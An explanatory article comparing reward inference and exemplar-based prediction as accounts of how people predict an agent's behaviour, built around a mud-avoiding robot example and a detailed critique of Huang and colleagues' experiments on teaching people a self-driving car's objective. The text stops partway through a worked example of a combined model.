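# How people predict an agent's behaviour: comparison with remembered examples or inference of its objective

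## Two ways to predict what an agent will do

In psychology and robotics, an agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a pedestrian, a delivery robot, or a program that picks a patient's drugs. People who have watched an agent for a while usually have some idea of what it will do next, even in situations where they have never seen it act. There are two standard accounts of how they form that idea. In the first, the observer recalls the past case most like the new one and expects the agent to do the same again. In the second, the observer works out what the agent is trying to achieve and predicts what it will do in the new situation to achieve it.

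The two methods often give the same prediction, but when they differ, the difference can matter to someone riding in a self-driving car. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes a car that needs to change lanes quickly before a right turn and suddenly brakes to merge behind another car. Passengers who know that the car puts safety far ahead of speed will expect the braking, which may frighten those who don't. How people make predictions also matters when explaining a machine to its users. Engineers often do this by showing a few examples of its behaviour, and *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) argues that the right examples to show depend on how the viewer will generalise from them.

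### A robot, some mud and a longer detour

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) uses a delivery robot that has to carry a package across a map with mud on it. A version of this task with one unknown number is enough to show how the two strategies differ.

Each step adds 1 to the robot's penalty, and crossing the mud adds a further $m$. The robot always takes the route with the lowest total penalty. The observer knows the penalty for a step but not the value of $m$. On the first map, the straight route crosses the mud and the way round is 2 steps longer. The robot goes round. On the second map, the straight route also crosses mud, but the way round is 10 steps longer. The observer has to predict whether the robot will go round again.

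An observer who uses *nearest-neighbour prediction* expects the agent to do what it did in the most similar remembered situation. Here the observer remembers only one situation, in which the robot went round some mud, so they predict another detour, even if it would take 100 extra steps.

An observer who uses *reward inference* starts from the length of the detour. The robot took 2 extra steps to avoid the mud, so $m$ must be greater than 2 (at exactly 2, the robot would have had no reason to prefer either route). The detour doesn't show how much greater. Suppose the observer initially treated every value between 0 and 20 as equally likely. The detour rules out the values from 0 to 2 and leaves the rest equally likely, over a range of 18 units. On the second map, the robot takes the detour only if $m$ exceeds 10, which covers 10 of those 18 units, so the chance of a detour is 10/18, or about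 0.56.

That number depends heavily on what the observer already believed about robots and mud, because one detour is weak evidence about the size of the penalty for mud. If the observer had started with a range of 0 to 12, the same calculation would give 2/10. With a range of 0 to 100, it would give 90/98, or about 92%.

### Predicting from an inferred reward

Describing this calculation in general requires four terms. A *state* is everything about the situation that is relevant to the choice, which here means the locations of the robot, the mud and the package's destination. An *action* is a single move. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each state, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that results from following it.

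A *reward function*, or objective function, is a rule that scores outcomes, and the observer assumes that the agent maximises it. Researchers in this field mostly write it as a weighted sum of features,

$$R(s,a,s') = \sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(s,a,s'),$$

where $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action, $s'$ the state it leads to, each $\phi_k$ a measurable feature of the move and each $w_k$ its weight. The robot above has two features, one that equals 1 when a move crosses mud and one that equals 1 for every move, with weights $-m$ and $-1$. Lee and colleagues add a battery-charging station, and their robot's true weights stand in the proportion $-3$ for mud, $3.5$ for recharging and $-1$ per action. For a car the features might be efficiency and distance from other vehicles. Only the ratios between weights affect behaviour. Doubling all of them leaves the best route where it was, which is why the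 example can fix the price of a step at 1 without losing anything.

Write $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_n$ for the trajectories the observer has seen and $E_1,\dots,E_n$ for the maps on which the agent produced them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives the observer's belief about the weights:

$$P(w\mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n)\;\propto\;P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(\xi_i\mid w,E_i).$$

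Here $P(w)$ is the observer's prior belief, and $P(\xi_i\mid w,E_i)$ is the probability of the trajectory for an agent with weights $w$. In the simplest case, which Huang and colleagues call exact inference, this probability is constant for every $w$ that makes the trajectory optimal and zero for the rest. Each observation then rules out the weights under which the agent would have taken a different route, as the first detour ruled out every $m$ below 2. Their approximate-inference models relax this rule for observers who cannot tell exactly whether a route is optimal.

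What remains is planning. For each candidate still standing, the observer works out what the agent would do on the new map $E'$, and then averages over the candidates according to how probable they are:

$$P(\xi'\mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n,E')=\sum_w P(\xi'\mid w,E')\,P(w\mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n).$$

When the unknown is continuous, as $m$ is, the sum becomes an integral. For the second map, this integral is $\int_{10}^{20}\tfrac{1}{18}\,dm = 10/18$, the figure above.

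*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) algorithms compute a reward function from observed behaviour. Engineers built them so that machines could learn from human experts, and the studies of human prediction use them as models of the person watching. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed because several reward functions can have the same optimal policy. In the mud example, every $m$ above 2 fits the first detour equally well.

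The best-known formal statement of the idea as a theory of what people do is *Action understanding as inverse planning*, by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009). They wanted to make precise the philosopher Daniel Dennett's informal view that people expect an agent to pursue its desires efficiently, given what it believes. Research on infants by György Gergely and colleagues had suggested a simpler version that leaves out beliefs and uses only the goal, the surroundings and the action. Baker and colleagues turned this version into a planning model. A figure in a maze incurs a small penalty for each move until it reaches its goal, so it should take a short path, though it may err. The probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta V}$, where $V$ is the action's expected value and a higher $\beta$ means a more reliable agent. The observer uses Bayes' rule to infer the probable goal from the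 path, then uses the model to predict the next path. A goal in these mazes is narrower than a set of weights, but the inference has the same form.

### Predicting from similar cases

The rival strategy comes from research on how people sort things into categories. In *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, Medin and Schaffer (1978) proposed that people decide whether a new object belongs to a category by recalling similar stored examples, rather than by applying a rule or comparing the object with a mental average of the category. They described this process as "a device for reasoning by analogy". In their formula, the evidence for a category is the new object's summed similarity to the stored members of that category, divided by its summed similarity to all stored examples. Across four experiments with geometric shapes and schematic faces, the theory consistently explained people's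 answers better than a class of rival theories in which each feature contributes separately. The psychologist Robert Nosofsky extended it in 1986 as the generalized context model.

To predict an agent, put its action in the place of the category. Let the observer remember situations $s_1,\dots,s_n$ in which the agent took actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$. The probability of action $a$ in a new situation $s$ is then

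$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{\sum_{i:\,a_i=a} e^{-c\,d(s,s_i)}}{\sum_{i} e^{-c\,d(s,s_i)}},$$

where $d$ measures how different two situations are and $c$ sets how fast similarity falls off with difference. This is an *exemplar model*: all the stored examples count, each weighted by its similarity to the new case. As $c$ grows, the closest example swamps the others, and in the limit the formula becomes nearest-neighbour prediction. Medin and Schaffer themselves considered the possibility that people judge by the first example that comes to mind.

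Suppose the observer has watched the robot on three maps. It went round the mud when that took 2 extra steps and when it took 4, but went straight through when going round would have taken 14. On the new map, going round would take 10 extra steps. The observer compares maps only by the number of extra steps, so the new map differs from the other three by 8, 6 and 4. With $c=0.25$, the two detours together have slightly less weight than the one crossing, and the predicted chance of a detour is 0.49. With $c=1$ it drops to 0.13, and in the nearest-neighbour limit it drops to zero. Reward inference from the same three maps, with the same starting range as before, places $m$ between 4 and 14 and gives a 0.40 chance of a detour.

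If the observer adds up the differences between two situations feature by feature, the exponential makes similarity multiply across features, because $e^{-(d_1+d_2)}=e^{-d_1}e^{-d_2}$. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* credits Nosofsky with noticing that this gives the multiplicative rule in Medin and Schaffer's original theory. Under that rule, a single large difference can outweigh any number of resemblances. Medin and Schaffer's example is a mannequin, which looks like a person in most ways but which nobody would call a person. The rule also favours a close match and a distant one over two middling ones. Suppose each mismatched feature multiplies similarity by $s$, a number between 0 and 1. An example that differs in one feature and another that differs in three contribute a total of $s+s^3$, while two examples that each differ in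 two features contribute $2s^2$. The first total is always larger, by $s(1-s)^2$. At $s=0.5$, the totals are 0.625 and 0.5.

Medin and Schaffer's experiments used shapes and faces, so they only indirectly support the idea that people predict agents this way. Lage and colleagues cite this category research as a reason to model an observer who predicts an agent's action from the actions taken in similar states, "with no concept of reward or goal". Their second reason is that human planners sometimes repeat what worked in a situation before instead of working out the consequences. People who choose their own actions this way might predict other people's actions the same way, though this is also an argument from analogy. Computer scientists call a model that maps situations directly to actions an *imitation-learning model*.

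### What each strategy costs the observer

A person who predicts from cases needs very little beyond a store of cases and the ability to retrieve the relevant ones. The corresponding algorithm in machine learning, behavioural cloning, copies an expert from recorded pairs of states and actions. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) lists among its advantages that it requires little computation and no knowledge of the reward or of how the environment responds to actions. This does not establish whether predicting from cases takes little effort for a person with an ordinary memory.

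Predictions from remembered examples depend on which features the observer compares, which is a less obvious drawback of the method. Two maps can resemble each other in the position of the mud, the length of the detour or the colour of the background. Medin and Schaffer allow for this through selective attention, in which a person who concentrates on one feature during learning may store little about the rest. An observer who remembers the first map as "mud in the way" will expect a detour on the second, but will have no close match to draw on if they remember it as "short detour available".

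Reward inference needs far less storage than remembering examples. The observer in the mud example has to remember only the two ends of a range, however many maps there are. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes an early paper on IRL in which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell wrote that a reward function "often provides a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than a policy does. An inferred reward function also carries over to environments nobody has seen. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021), Ho and Griffiths make the same point about the economic theory of rational choice, in which anyone who knows how much a rational agent values each outcome can directly derive its decisions in a new environment.

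To infer an agent's reward, the observer needs a set of candidate rewards and must know which features matter; Huang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both assume that the person knows the features. If the true reward is not in the set, even good inference will not find it. The observer must then plan on the agent's behalf under each candidate, both to check it against the observed behaviour and to predict the new case. Baker and colleagues describe the inverse problem as significantly harder than planning, since it takes strong prior knowledge and a search through what may be a very large space of explanations. Planning also requires some grasp of what actions lead to. It is harder to predict what a dose of a drug does to six blood measurements than where a step to the left takes a robot, and Lage and colleagues expected people to have more trouble with reward inference in a setting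 like the drug example.

Reward inference can also go wrong even when the observer reasons perfectly. The robot may have gone round the mud because a gate was shut. An observer who attributes the detour to a penalty for crossing mud will apply a mistaken penalty to every later map. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of algorithms that learn how people choose routes through cities, similarly states that a learned reward transfers to new conditions only if it captures a stable preference rather than a peculiarity of the place where the data came from.

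### Which new situations separate the two

In a *transfer test*, the observer predicts what the agent will do in a changed situation, carefully chosen so that the two strategies give different answers. Suppose the earlier observer, who has seen just one detour of 2 extra steps, is shown a new map where the detour takes $k$ extra steps, with $k$ between 2 and 20. Under reward inference, the predicted chance of another detour is $(20-k)/18$.

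| Extra steps on the new map | Nearest-neighbour prediction | Chance of a detour by reward inference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | detour | 1.00 |
| 4 | detour | 0.89 |
| 10 | detour | 0.56 |
| 11 | detour | 0.50 |
| 16 | detour | 0.22 |
| 20 | detour | 0.00 |

On the 10-step map, an observer using either strategy will answer "round", so an experimenter who asks only "round or through?" cannot tell which strategy the observer is using. The strategies differ in confidence at that distance, and the experimenter would have to ask for a probability to detect this. Past 11 steps, the answers also differ. Lee and colleagues describe a case where the detour is too long to be worthwhile. The robot's penalty for mud is only three times its penalty for a step. A person who has seen it take a two-action detour may reasonably expect it to take a four-action one, and will be surprised when it goes straight through.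 They attribute the mistaken expectation to a belief that the penalty for mud is very high, but simply repeating the first case would produce the same expectation.

More examples don't necessarily help distinguish the two strategies. Once the observer has seen the robot go straight through where the detour took 4 extra steps, reward inference places $m$ between 2 and 4 and predicts a crossing on the 10-step map. The remembered map with the closest detour length is now the 4-step one, which also points to a crossing. Some situations are useless both as examples and as tests. Huang and colleagues observe that a car alone on a motorway keeps its lane and drives at the speed limit whatever its trade-off between efficiency and distance from other cars. The best candidates for a transfer test resemble a remembered situation in most respects but differ in the one quantity that determines how the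 agent resolves its trade-off. Even then, the test assumes something about how the observer measures similarity, and for some measures the two strategies formally overlap.

The same difficulty arose in Baker and colleagues' maze experiments. In the first, 16 people watched a figure move and rated which of three marked goals it was heading for. The best inverse-planning model correlated with their ratings at 0.97. A crude rule, that the goal is whatever the figure last moved towards, reached 0.96. The two gave similar predictions on most trials, and the rule clearly failed only on trials where a wall had a gap in it. When the figure walked round such a wall and its latest moves fitted goals A and B equally well, the rule made the two goals about equally likely, but people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because a figure heading for B would have used the gap.

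A later experiment in the same series comes closer to a transfer test. Twenty-three people saw up to four paths by the same figure. After each path, they judged whether the figure, from a different starting point, would take a direct route or one that ran through a particular spot on the way. People expected the indirect route if the figure had earlier gone out of its way to pass through that spot, but the direct route if it had passed through because a wall left no shorter path. An observer who simply expected the figure to pass through the same spot again would have predicted the indirect route in both conditions. A model that infers intermediate goals correlated with the ratings at 0.96, compared with 0.54 for an extended version of the crude rule. But Baker and colleagues did not fit an exemplar model to these judgements, so we don't know how well one with a sensible measure of similarity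 would have done.

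## An experiment on teaching people a self-driving car's objective

A car passenger usually knows the destination, unlike the people in Baker and colleagues' maze experiments, who had to work out where a figure was going. The passenger needs to predict how the car will get there, which depends on the weights in its reward function. Huang and colleagues ran an experiment to find out which examples of a car's driving would best teach people those weights. They hoped a few well-chosen drives would give passengers a feel for the car that might otherwise take hours of riding. Choosing the drives requires a model of how the viewer learns, and all the models they started with were versions of reward inference. The participants' mistakes were the first evidence that people were learning in some other way.

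### The car and the road

The simulated motorway has three lanes and one other car. The robot car always starts in the middle lane at the same speed, and it must either go straight or move into the right-hand lane. The other car can start in any lane, at 16 different distances ahead or behind and at 13 different speeds. It then either holds its speed or changes to one of four final speeds over one of four lengths of time, which makes 17 possibilities. Together, these options give 2 × 3 × 16 × 13 × 17 = 21,216 environments.

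These fall into four classes, each with two *manoeuvre types*, or clusters of similar trajectories. The counts below come from Huang's (2019) dissertation, *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, which covers the same experiment in more detail.

| Class | Situation | Manoeuvre types | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | The robot car must move right, and the other car is in the right-hand lane | Speed up and merge ahead; slow down and merge behind | 3,536 |
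| Braking | The robot car must go straight on, and the other car is in front | Stay behind; change lanes and pass | 1,768 |
| Tailgating | The robot car must go straight on, and the other car is behind | Change lanes; speed up | 1,768 |
| Other | The other car is not in the way | Move right; go straight on | 14,144 |

Two-thirds of the environments are in the last class, where the robot car's driving reveals as little about its weights as it would on an empty motorway.

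The reward function has five features, all of them penalties. The first, with a weight of −64, grows as the robot car gets closer to the other car. It follows a bell-shaped curve stretched along the other car's direction of travel, so the penalty is larger close behind that car than at the same distance to its side. The other four penalise acceleration and braking (weight −0.1), departures from the starting speed (−1), turning (−0.1) and distance from the goal (−0.5). Huang and colleagues chose these weights to describe a car that is not overly cautious about other traffic. The −64 isn't comparable with the other weights, because the researchers rescaled the last four features to run from 0 to 1 and left the first on its own scale. Every participant in the study learned about this one car.

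### How exactly the viewer can judge a drive

Each model of the viewer starts with 1,000 equally likely candidate sets of weights and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule after each drive. Exact inference keeps only the candidates that make the drive optimal. This test is very strict for a car because its path and speed can vary continuously, so a slight change in the weights usually changes the best drive slightly, and an exact learner would distinguish the two drives.

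Huang and colleagues relaxed this standard in two ways. Let $\xi_E$ be the drive the viewer sees in environment $E$, and $\xi_E^{w}$ the best drive there for a car with weights $w$. A learner who uses *deterministic elimination* keeps a candidate as long as the two drives are close enough:

$$P(\xi_E\mid w)\;\propto\;\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } d(\xi_E^{w},\xi_E)\le\tau,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

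A learner who uses *probabilistic down-weighting* never rules a candidate out, but makes it less likely the further apart the drives are:

$$P(\xi_E\mid w)\;\propto\;e^{-\lambda\, d(\xi_E^{w},\xi_E)}.$$

A larger threshold $\tau$, or a smaller $\lambda$, describes someone who is slower to give up on a candidate.

Both formulas need a measure of the distance $d$ between two drives, and Huang and colleagues tried three. The reward-based distance is the amount of reward that a car with weights $w$ would lose by driving as the observed car did:

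$$d_{\text{reward}}=w^\top\mu(\xi_E^{w})-w^\top\mu(\xi_E),$$

where $\mu$ adds up each feature over the whole drive. It describes someone who has trouble telling a good drive from a slightly better one. The Euclidean distance is the average gap between the car's positions in the two drives at the same moments,

$$d_{\text{Euclidean}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert s_t^{w}-s_t\rVert,$$

and describes someone who confuses drives that look alike. The manoeuvre-based distance is zero if both drives belong to the same manoeuvre type and infinite otherwise. A learner who uses it sees only that the car merged behind, and ignores how much room it left.

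The robot from the mud example shows how much the choice of distance matters. It took a detour of 2 extra steps, which is optimal only if the mud penalty $m$ is at least 2. If $m$ were 1.5, the best route would go straight through the mud, and its total reward would be 0.5 higher than the detour's. An exact learner therefore discards 1.5. A learner with the reward-based distance and a threshold of 1 keeps 1.5 and every other value down to 1. A learner who down-weights by the same distance with $\lambda=1$ multiplies the probability of 1.5 by $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61. A learner with the Euclidean distance has to treat 1.9 and 0.1 alike, because every $m$ below 2 leads to the same straight route and therefore to the same distance from the detour.

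The two ways of updating and three distances give six combinations but only five distinct models, because with the manoeuvre-based distance both formulas keep every candidate at distance zero and reject the rest. Exact inference is the special case of deterministic elimination with the reward-based distance and $\tau=0$. The probabilistic version with the reward-based distance has the same form as maximum-entropy IRL, an algorithm for learning from demonstrators who make mistakes. Here it models the viewer's mistakes instead, since the car drives perfectly.

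### Choosing the examples

For each model, an algorithm built a sequence of examples to teach a learner of that kind. It searched all the environments for the one where watching the car would lead the learner to assign the highest probability to the true weights. It then updated the learner's belief and repeated the search. The sequence ended after ten examples, or earlier if no further example would help.

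For a learner who uses deterministic elimination, this method picks the example that rules out the most wrong candidates at each step. When $N$ equally likely candidates remain, the true weights have probability $1/N$. The resulting sequence is provably close to the best possible, although picking one example at a time could in principle produce a poor one. An example rules out the same candidates whenever it appears, so saving it for later gains nothing. Lee (2024) later studied the same problem of teaching reward functions to people through demonstrations.

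Huang and colleagues did not estimate $\tau$ and $\lambda$ from human data. They tried powers of ten from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{5}$ and kept the value that led the algorithm to choose the most distinct examples, provided that the examples after the first raised the probability of the true weights by at least 0.1. They reasoned that people can learn from examples but need more than one or two. This reasoning is sensible, but the models' predictions are sensitive to the setting. Huang simulated learners who were half as quick to give up on candidates as the algorithm assumed, and they learned almost nothing from any of the sequences. Learners who were twice as quick as assumed learned well from all the sequences designed for reward-based or Euclidean learners.

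The exact learner needed only one example. In the environment that the algorithm chose, every wrong candidate's best drive differed at least slightly from the true one's, so one drive eliminated them all. The exact learner also did perfectly after a random set of examples. If people learned this way, it would hardly matter which examples they saw. Simulated approximate learners, however, learned very little from the random set. Each did best with the sequence designed for it, but the two sequences based on Euclidean distance also worked well for most of the others.

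### What the participants learned

Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and divided them among six conditions, one for exact inference and one for each approximate model. Each person watched their condition's sequence of drives, one at a time. At the end, 30 people could not correctly name the car's two possible goals. The researchers took this as a sign of inattention and excluded them, leaving 161.

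The test had six new environments, one for each manoeuvre type in the merging, braking and tailgating classes. In each environment, participants saw four drives, two of each manoeuvre type, and picked the one that best matched the car's driving style. They also rated their confidence in each of the four from 1 to 7. The score for a test was the confidence rating of the chosen drive if it was correct and minus that rating if it was wrong, so a confident wrong answer scored lower than an unsure one.

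An average score of zero is better than chance. Someone who guesses at random is right a quarter of the time and, with a constant confidence of 4, would average −2. Someone who always recognises the right type of manoeuvre, but can't tell the two drives of that type apart, is right half the time and would average zero. Individual scores can range from −7 to 7, but the average scores that Huang plots fit on an axis from −2.5 to 1.5, so even the best sequences taught people only a modest amount about this car.

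Among the approximate models, sequences based on Euclidean distance led to the highest scores and those based on reward to the lowest, but the difference was not statistically significant ($F(2,163)=2.69$, $p=.07$). (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the conditions had the same effect, and researchers usually require it to be below .05.) The 163 should be smaller than the number of scores in the analysis, yet only 161 people were left in the study. Huang and colleagues may have counted the group with the manoeuvre-based sequence twice, because that model belongs to both the deterministic and the probabilistic half of the design. Whether the model eliminated candidates or down-weighted them made no detectable difference.

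The best of the five sequences came from deterministic elimination with Euclidean distance. People who saw it scored significantly higher than people who saw the single example chosen for an exact learner ($p=.025$). Huang and colleagues take this result as support for their main hypothesis, that allowing for approximate inference improves teaching. But they chose this model for the comparison because it had done best, and multiplying the p-value by five to correct for the five possible comparisons raises it to about .13. Most of the other approximate models did little better than exact inference.

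Participants in the exact-inference condition saw only one drive, while those in the other conditions saw more, so the number of examples might explain the difference. Huang and colleagues found almost no correlation between the number of examples and performance ($r=.03$), and concluded that the quality of the examples matters more than the quantity. This check is weak because everyone in a condition saw the same sequence, so the study compared only a handful of sequences, which differed in content as well as length. A poor choice of examples could easily have hidden a benefit from seeing more of them.

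How people learn is also hard to infer from these scores. Huang and colleagues suggest that people keep a candidate when its best drive looks like the one they saw, which would explain why the Euclidean sequences did best. But those sequences had also taught most of the simulated learners well, including ones that used other distances, so they may be good examples for almost any viewer.

Another possible explanation, from Huang's dissertation, is that participants overlooked one of the features. They watched the drives as videos, where hard braking is much less obvious than from a car seat. In a simulation with learners who ignored acceleration, the sequence for deterministic elimination with Euclidean distance again taught best. No set of weights on the remaining features fits everything such learners see. Leaving out acceleration changes the best drive in half of the environments chosen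 as examples, and its manoeuvre type in 21% of them, so an exact learner would reject even the correct trade-off between the other features.

Huang and colleagues also compared the best teaching sequence with what a passenger might happen to see without any teaching. They recruited 33 more people, kept 28, and showed them the car in eight random environments. The group that saw the best sequence scored higher on average than this random group, but the difference was not significant ($p=.23$). The group that saw the single example for an exact learner appeared to do worse than the random group.

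To avoid an unusually lucky or unlucky set of random examples, they generated 1,000 random sequences, ranked them by how well each would teach an exact learner, and used the middle one. This ranking may not have helped much. If the chosen sequence was the random one that taught the exact learner perfectly in the simulations, at least half of the 1,000 sequences were tied for first place, and the middle one could have been anywhere from very good to very bad for a human viewer.

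### People who had seen only one manoeuvre

To find out why the teaching had not worked better, Huang and colleagues looked at the tests separately. Participants tended to do well when they had seen an example of the correct manoeuvre type, but those who had seen only the opposite type did worse than those who had seen neither. For example, people who had seen the car merge ahead but never behind tended to expect it to always merge ahead.

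Nearest-neighbour prediction would produce this mistake. A viewer who uses reward inference should treat the merge ahead as evidence of how the car weighs speed against safety. That viewer should still expect the car to merge behind when cutting in would leave too little room.

This evidence doesn't quite rule out reward inference, though. An extra example can never make an ideal learner's predictions worse on average over all the cars the learner considers possible, but it can make them worse for one particular car. Suppose the mud robot's true penalty is 3, so it will cross the mud where the detour takes 10 extra steps. An observer who initially considers every penalty from 0 to 20 equally likely gives this a probability of 10/20, or 0.50, before seeing any examples, and 8/18, or 0.44, after watching the robot take the 2-step detour. The prediction gets slightly worse even though the example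 is genuine and the reasoning is perfect. Nearest-neighbour prediction from the same example would put the probability of crossing at zero. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the size of the participants' mistake with the size that reward inference predicts for the same examples. The six test environments were not chosen with this comparison in mind.

The scoring probably also made the mistake look larger. A person who has seen only merges ahead will pick one of the two merges ahead in the test, and may be quite sure of it. If the right answer is a merge behind, answering with a confidence of 6 scores −6. Someone who has seen neither kind of merge is more likely to guess, and guessing with a steady confidence of 3 scores −1.5 on average. Most of the difference comes from confidence, since even the guesser is wrong three times out of four.

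Huang and colleagues turned the pattern into a count of "helpful" examples. Let $x$ be the number of examples a person has seen of the manoeuvre type that is correct in the test, and $y$ the number of the opposite type. Then

$$\text{helpful examples}=\begin{cases}x & \text{if } x>0,\\ -y & \text{if } x=0.\end{cases}$$

After two examples of merging ahead and none of merging behind, the count is 2 for a test where the car merges ahead and −2 for one where it merges behind. After one example of each, the count is 1 for both tests. The count correlated strongly with participants' scores ($r=.83$, $p=1.4\times10^{-11}$).

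This strong correlation would be more impressive if Huang and colleagues had predicted it in advance, but they defined the count after noticing the pattern and then tested it on the same data. The p-value also matches a sample of 42, the number of averages from seven groups and six tests. Each group produced six of those averages, so they are not independent, and the real uncertainty is greater than the p-value implies.

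The formula for helpful examples also differs from an ordinary exemplar model. Once a person has seen an example of the correct type, examples of the opposite type don't affect the count. For a merge-behind test, one example of merging behind gives a count of 1, with or without four examples of merging ahead. An exemplar model that treated all five examples as equally similar to the test would give merging behind a probability of 1/5. The count fits a simpler idea, that people don't consider a manoeuvre until they have seen the car perform it.

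This pattern also casts doubt on the comparison between approximate and exact inference. The exact-inference group had seen only one drive, and so at most one of the six tested manoeuvre types. Their low scores may have had little to do with how precisely people judge whether a drive is optimal. The pattern might also explain why random examples were hard to outperform. Of eight environments picked at random, fewer than three on average come from the merging, braking and tailgating classes, and about half of all such sequences contain no braking example. People who see no braking example learn nothing about braking, but they also form no false expectation about it.

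### Adding examples of every manoeuvre

*Coverage* means showing at least one example of every manoeuvre type. Huang, Held and colleagues, in *Enabling Robots to Communicate Reward Functions*, a workshop abstract, had already described a "hybrid algorithm" that chose examples for both coverage and what they would teach an approximate learner. For the follow-up experiment, Huang and colleagues added a bonus for coverage to the algorithm's objective:

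$$P(w^*\mid \xi_{E_1},\dots,\xi_{E_n})+\nu\sum_{c}\mathbf{1}[\text{the sequence contains manoeuvre type } c].$$

$w^*$ is the true set of weights, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. The algorithm kept $\nu$ at 0 while some example could appreciably raise the probability of the true weights. It then set $\nu$ to 1 and added the most informative example it could find of each missing manoeuvre type.

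This makes coverage a useful test of the reward-inference account. The algorithm calculates that a learner of the assumed kind would gain almost nothing from the extra examples. If people benefited from them anyway, the model of the learner would have to be wrong, although the error might be in its settings or features rather than in the idea that people infer rewards. Examples of both manoeuvre types can also help with reward inference, just as seeing both a detour and a crossing narrowed down the mud penalty.

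Huang and colleagues recruited 63 people for two new conditions and kept 53. One group saw the best teaching sequence with the missing manoeuvre types added. The other saw eight random environments, one for each manoeuvre type. The researchers compared these groups with earlier groups that had seen either the best sequence without these additions or ordinary random examples.

The main analysis tested whether coverage improved scores overall. Huang and colleagues report a marginal effect, $F(1,107)=1.82$, $p=.07$, but these two numbers are inconsistent. An $F$ of 1.82 with those degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about .18. A $t$ of 1.82 would give .07, so the most likely explanation may be that they printed a $t$ value as an $F$. In that case the p-value is correct and the $F$ should have been about 3.3. The dissertation repeats both figures. Neither p-value is below .05, and if the correct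 one is .18, the study offers very little direct evidence that adding coverage helped.

They then compared three groups with the people who had seen ordinary random examples.

| Examples shown | Comparison with ordinary random examples |
|---|---|
| Best teaching sequence | $p=.23$ |
| Random examples with coverage | $p=.159$ |
| Best teaching sequence with coverage | $p=.049$ |

The group with both coverage and a teaching sequence had the highest average score of the four and the only significant result, which only just passed the threshold. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for the number of tests, calling the result significant "modulo compensating for multiple hypotheses". Multiplying the p-value by three, for the three comparisons in the table, gives about .15.

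They also argue that the model of the learner must be useful, because coverage significantly beat the baseline with the teaching sequence (p = .049) but not with random examples (p = .159). But two groups that learned equally well could easily produce these p-values. A direct comparison of the two groups would test whether they differed, and Huang and colleagues don't report one.

In the journal version of the paper, Huang and colleagues conclude that their original models do not fully capture how people extrapolate from examples. In her dissertation, Huang considers several explanations for why coverage matters. People may learn directly what the car does in each kind of situation, without inferring any objective. They may infer an objective but think it changes with the situation, which makes it hard to apply to new situations. Or they may first predict which manoeuvre the car will choose,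 which requires having seen an example of each, and then use the car's objective to predict exactly how it will carry out that manoeuvre.

The last possibility could be tested with the same four answer options. People who reason that way should often choose the wrong manoeuvre type after one-sided examples, but when they choose the right type, they should usually pick the correct one of its two drives. Huang instead pursued the first explanation and built a combined model in which people expect a drive only if both reward inference and their remembered examples make it likely.

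## The combined model and how well it fits the driving data

Huang and colleagues chose examples using models of what a viewer believes about the car's weights. The combined model covers the next step, in which the viewer predicts what the car will do in a new environment. The participants' answers are direct evidence only about this step, because nobody asked them about weights. Huang and colleagues had argued in their 2017 conference paper that passengers don't need to be able to write down the car's reward function, or score a drive with it, as long as they have a rough sense of its trade-offs.

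The abstract of that paper ends by calling for more research on how people extrapolate from examples. In the 2019 journal version, Huang and colleagues proposed "a stronger model of human learning in this setting". Huang calls it a hybrid model, but it is different from the "hybrid algorithm" in the team's workshop abstract.

### How the model scores a drive

The model gives each possible drive $\xi'$ in the new environment $E'$ two scores. One is the ordinary prediction from reward inference, which averages over the candidate weights:

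$$S_{\text{reward}}(\xi')=\sum_w P(w\mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n)\,P(\xi'\mid w,E').$$

Here $P(\xi'\mid w,E')$ is presumably the same rule the viewer uses to judge candidates while learning. If so, the score for a viewer who uses deterministic elimination is the share of surviving candidates whose best drive in the new environment is close enough to $\xi'$.

The other score comes from the remembered examples. Huang took the idea from the research on categories by Medin and Schaffer and by Nosofsky:

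$$S_{\text{exemplar}}(\xi')=\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_E(E',E_i)\,g_T(\xi',\xi_i).$$

The function $g_E$ measures how similar the new environment is to a remembered one, and $g_T$ measures how similar the drive is to the one the viewer saw there. An ordinary exemplar model needs only $g_E$, because it counts the examples in which the agent took exactly the action in question. A car almost never repeats a drive exactly, so Huang also used $g_T$, which lets a remembered drive support similar drives.

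Both similarity functions are crude. Huang set $g_E$ to 1 if the two environments belong to the same class, such as merging, and to 0 otherwise. She set $g_T$ to 0 if the two drives are different types of manoeuvre. For drives of the same type, $g_T$ depends on the Euclidean distance between them. The car always starts from the same place at the same speed, so she could compare drives from different environments point by point.

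The combined model takes the smaller of the two scores:

$$P(\xi'\mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n,E')\;\propto\;\min\bigl(S_{\text{reward}}(\xi'),\,S_{\text{exemplar}}(\xi')\bigr).$$

Huang describes this as a model of a conservative viewer, who expects a drive only if both ways of reasoning make it likely. A viewer who has never seen the car merge behind will give that manoeuvre no weight, however well it would serve the car's apparent objective.

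### One merge and two gaps

To see what the minimum does, suppose the viewer thinks the car is one of three equally likely kinds, which differ in when they merge ahead of another car.

| Candidate car | Wide gap | Tight gap |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | ahead | ahead |
| Moderate | ahead | behind |
| Defensive | behind | behind |

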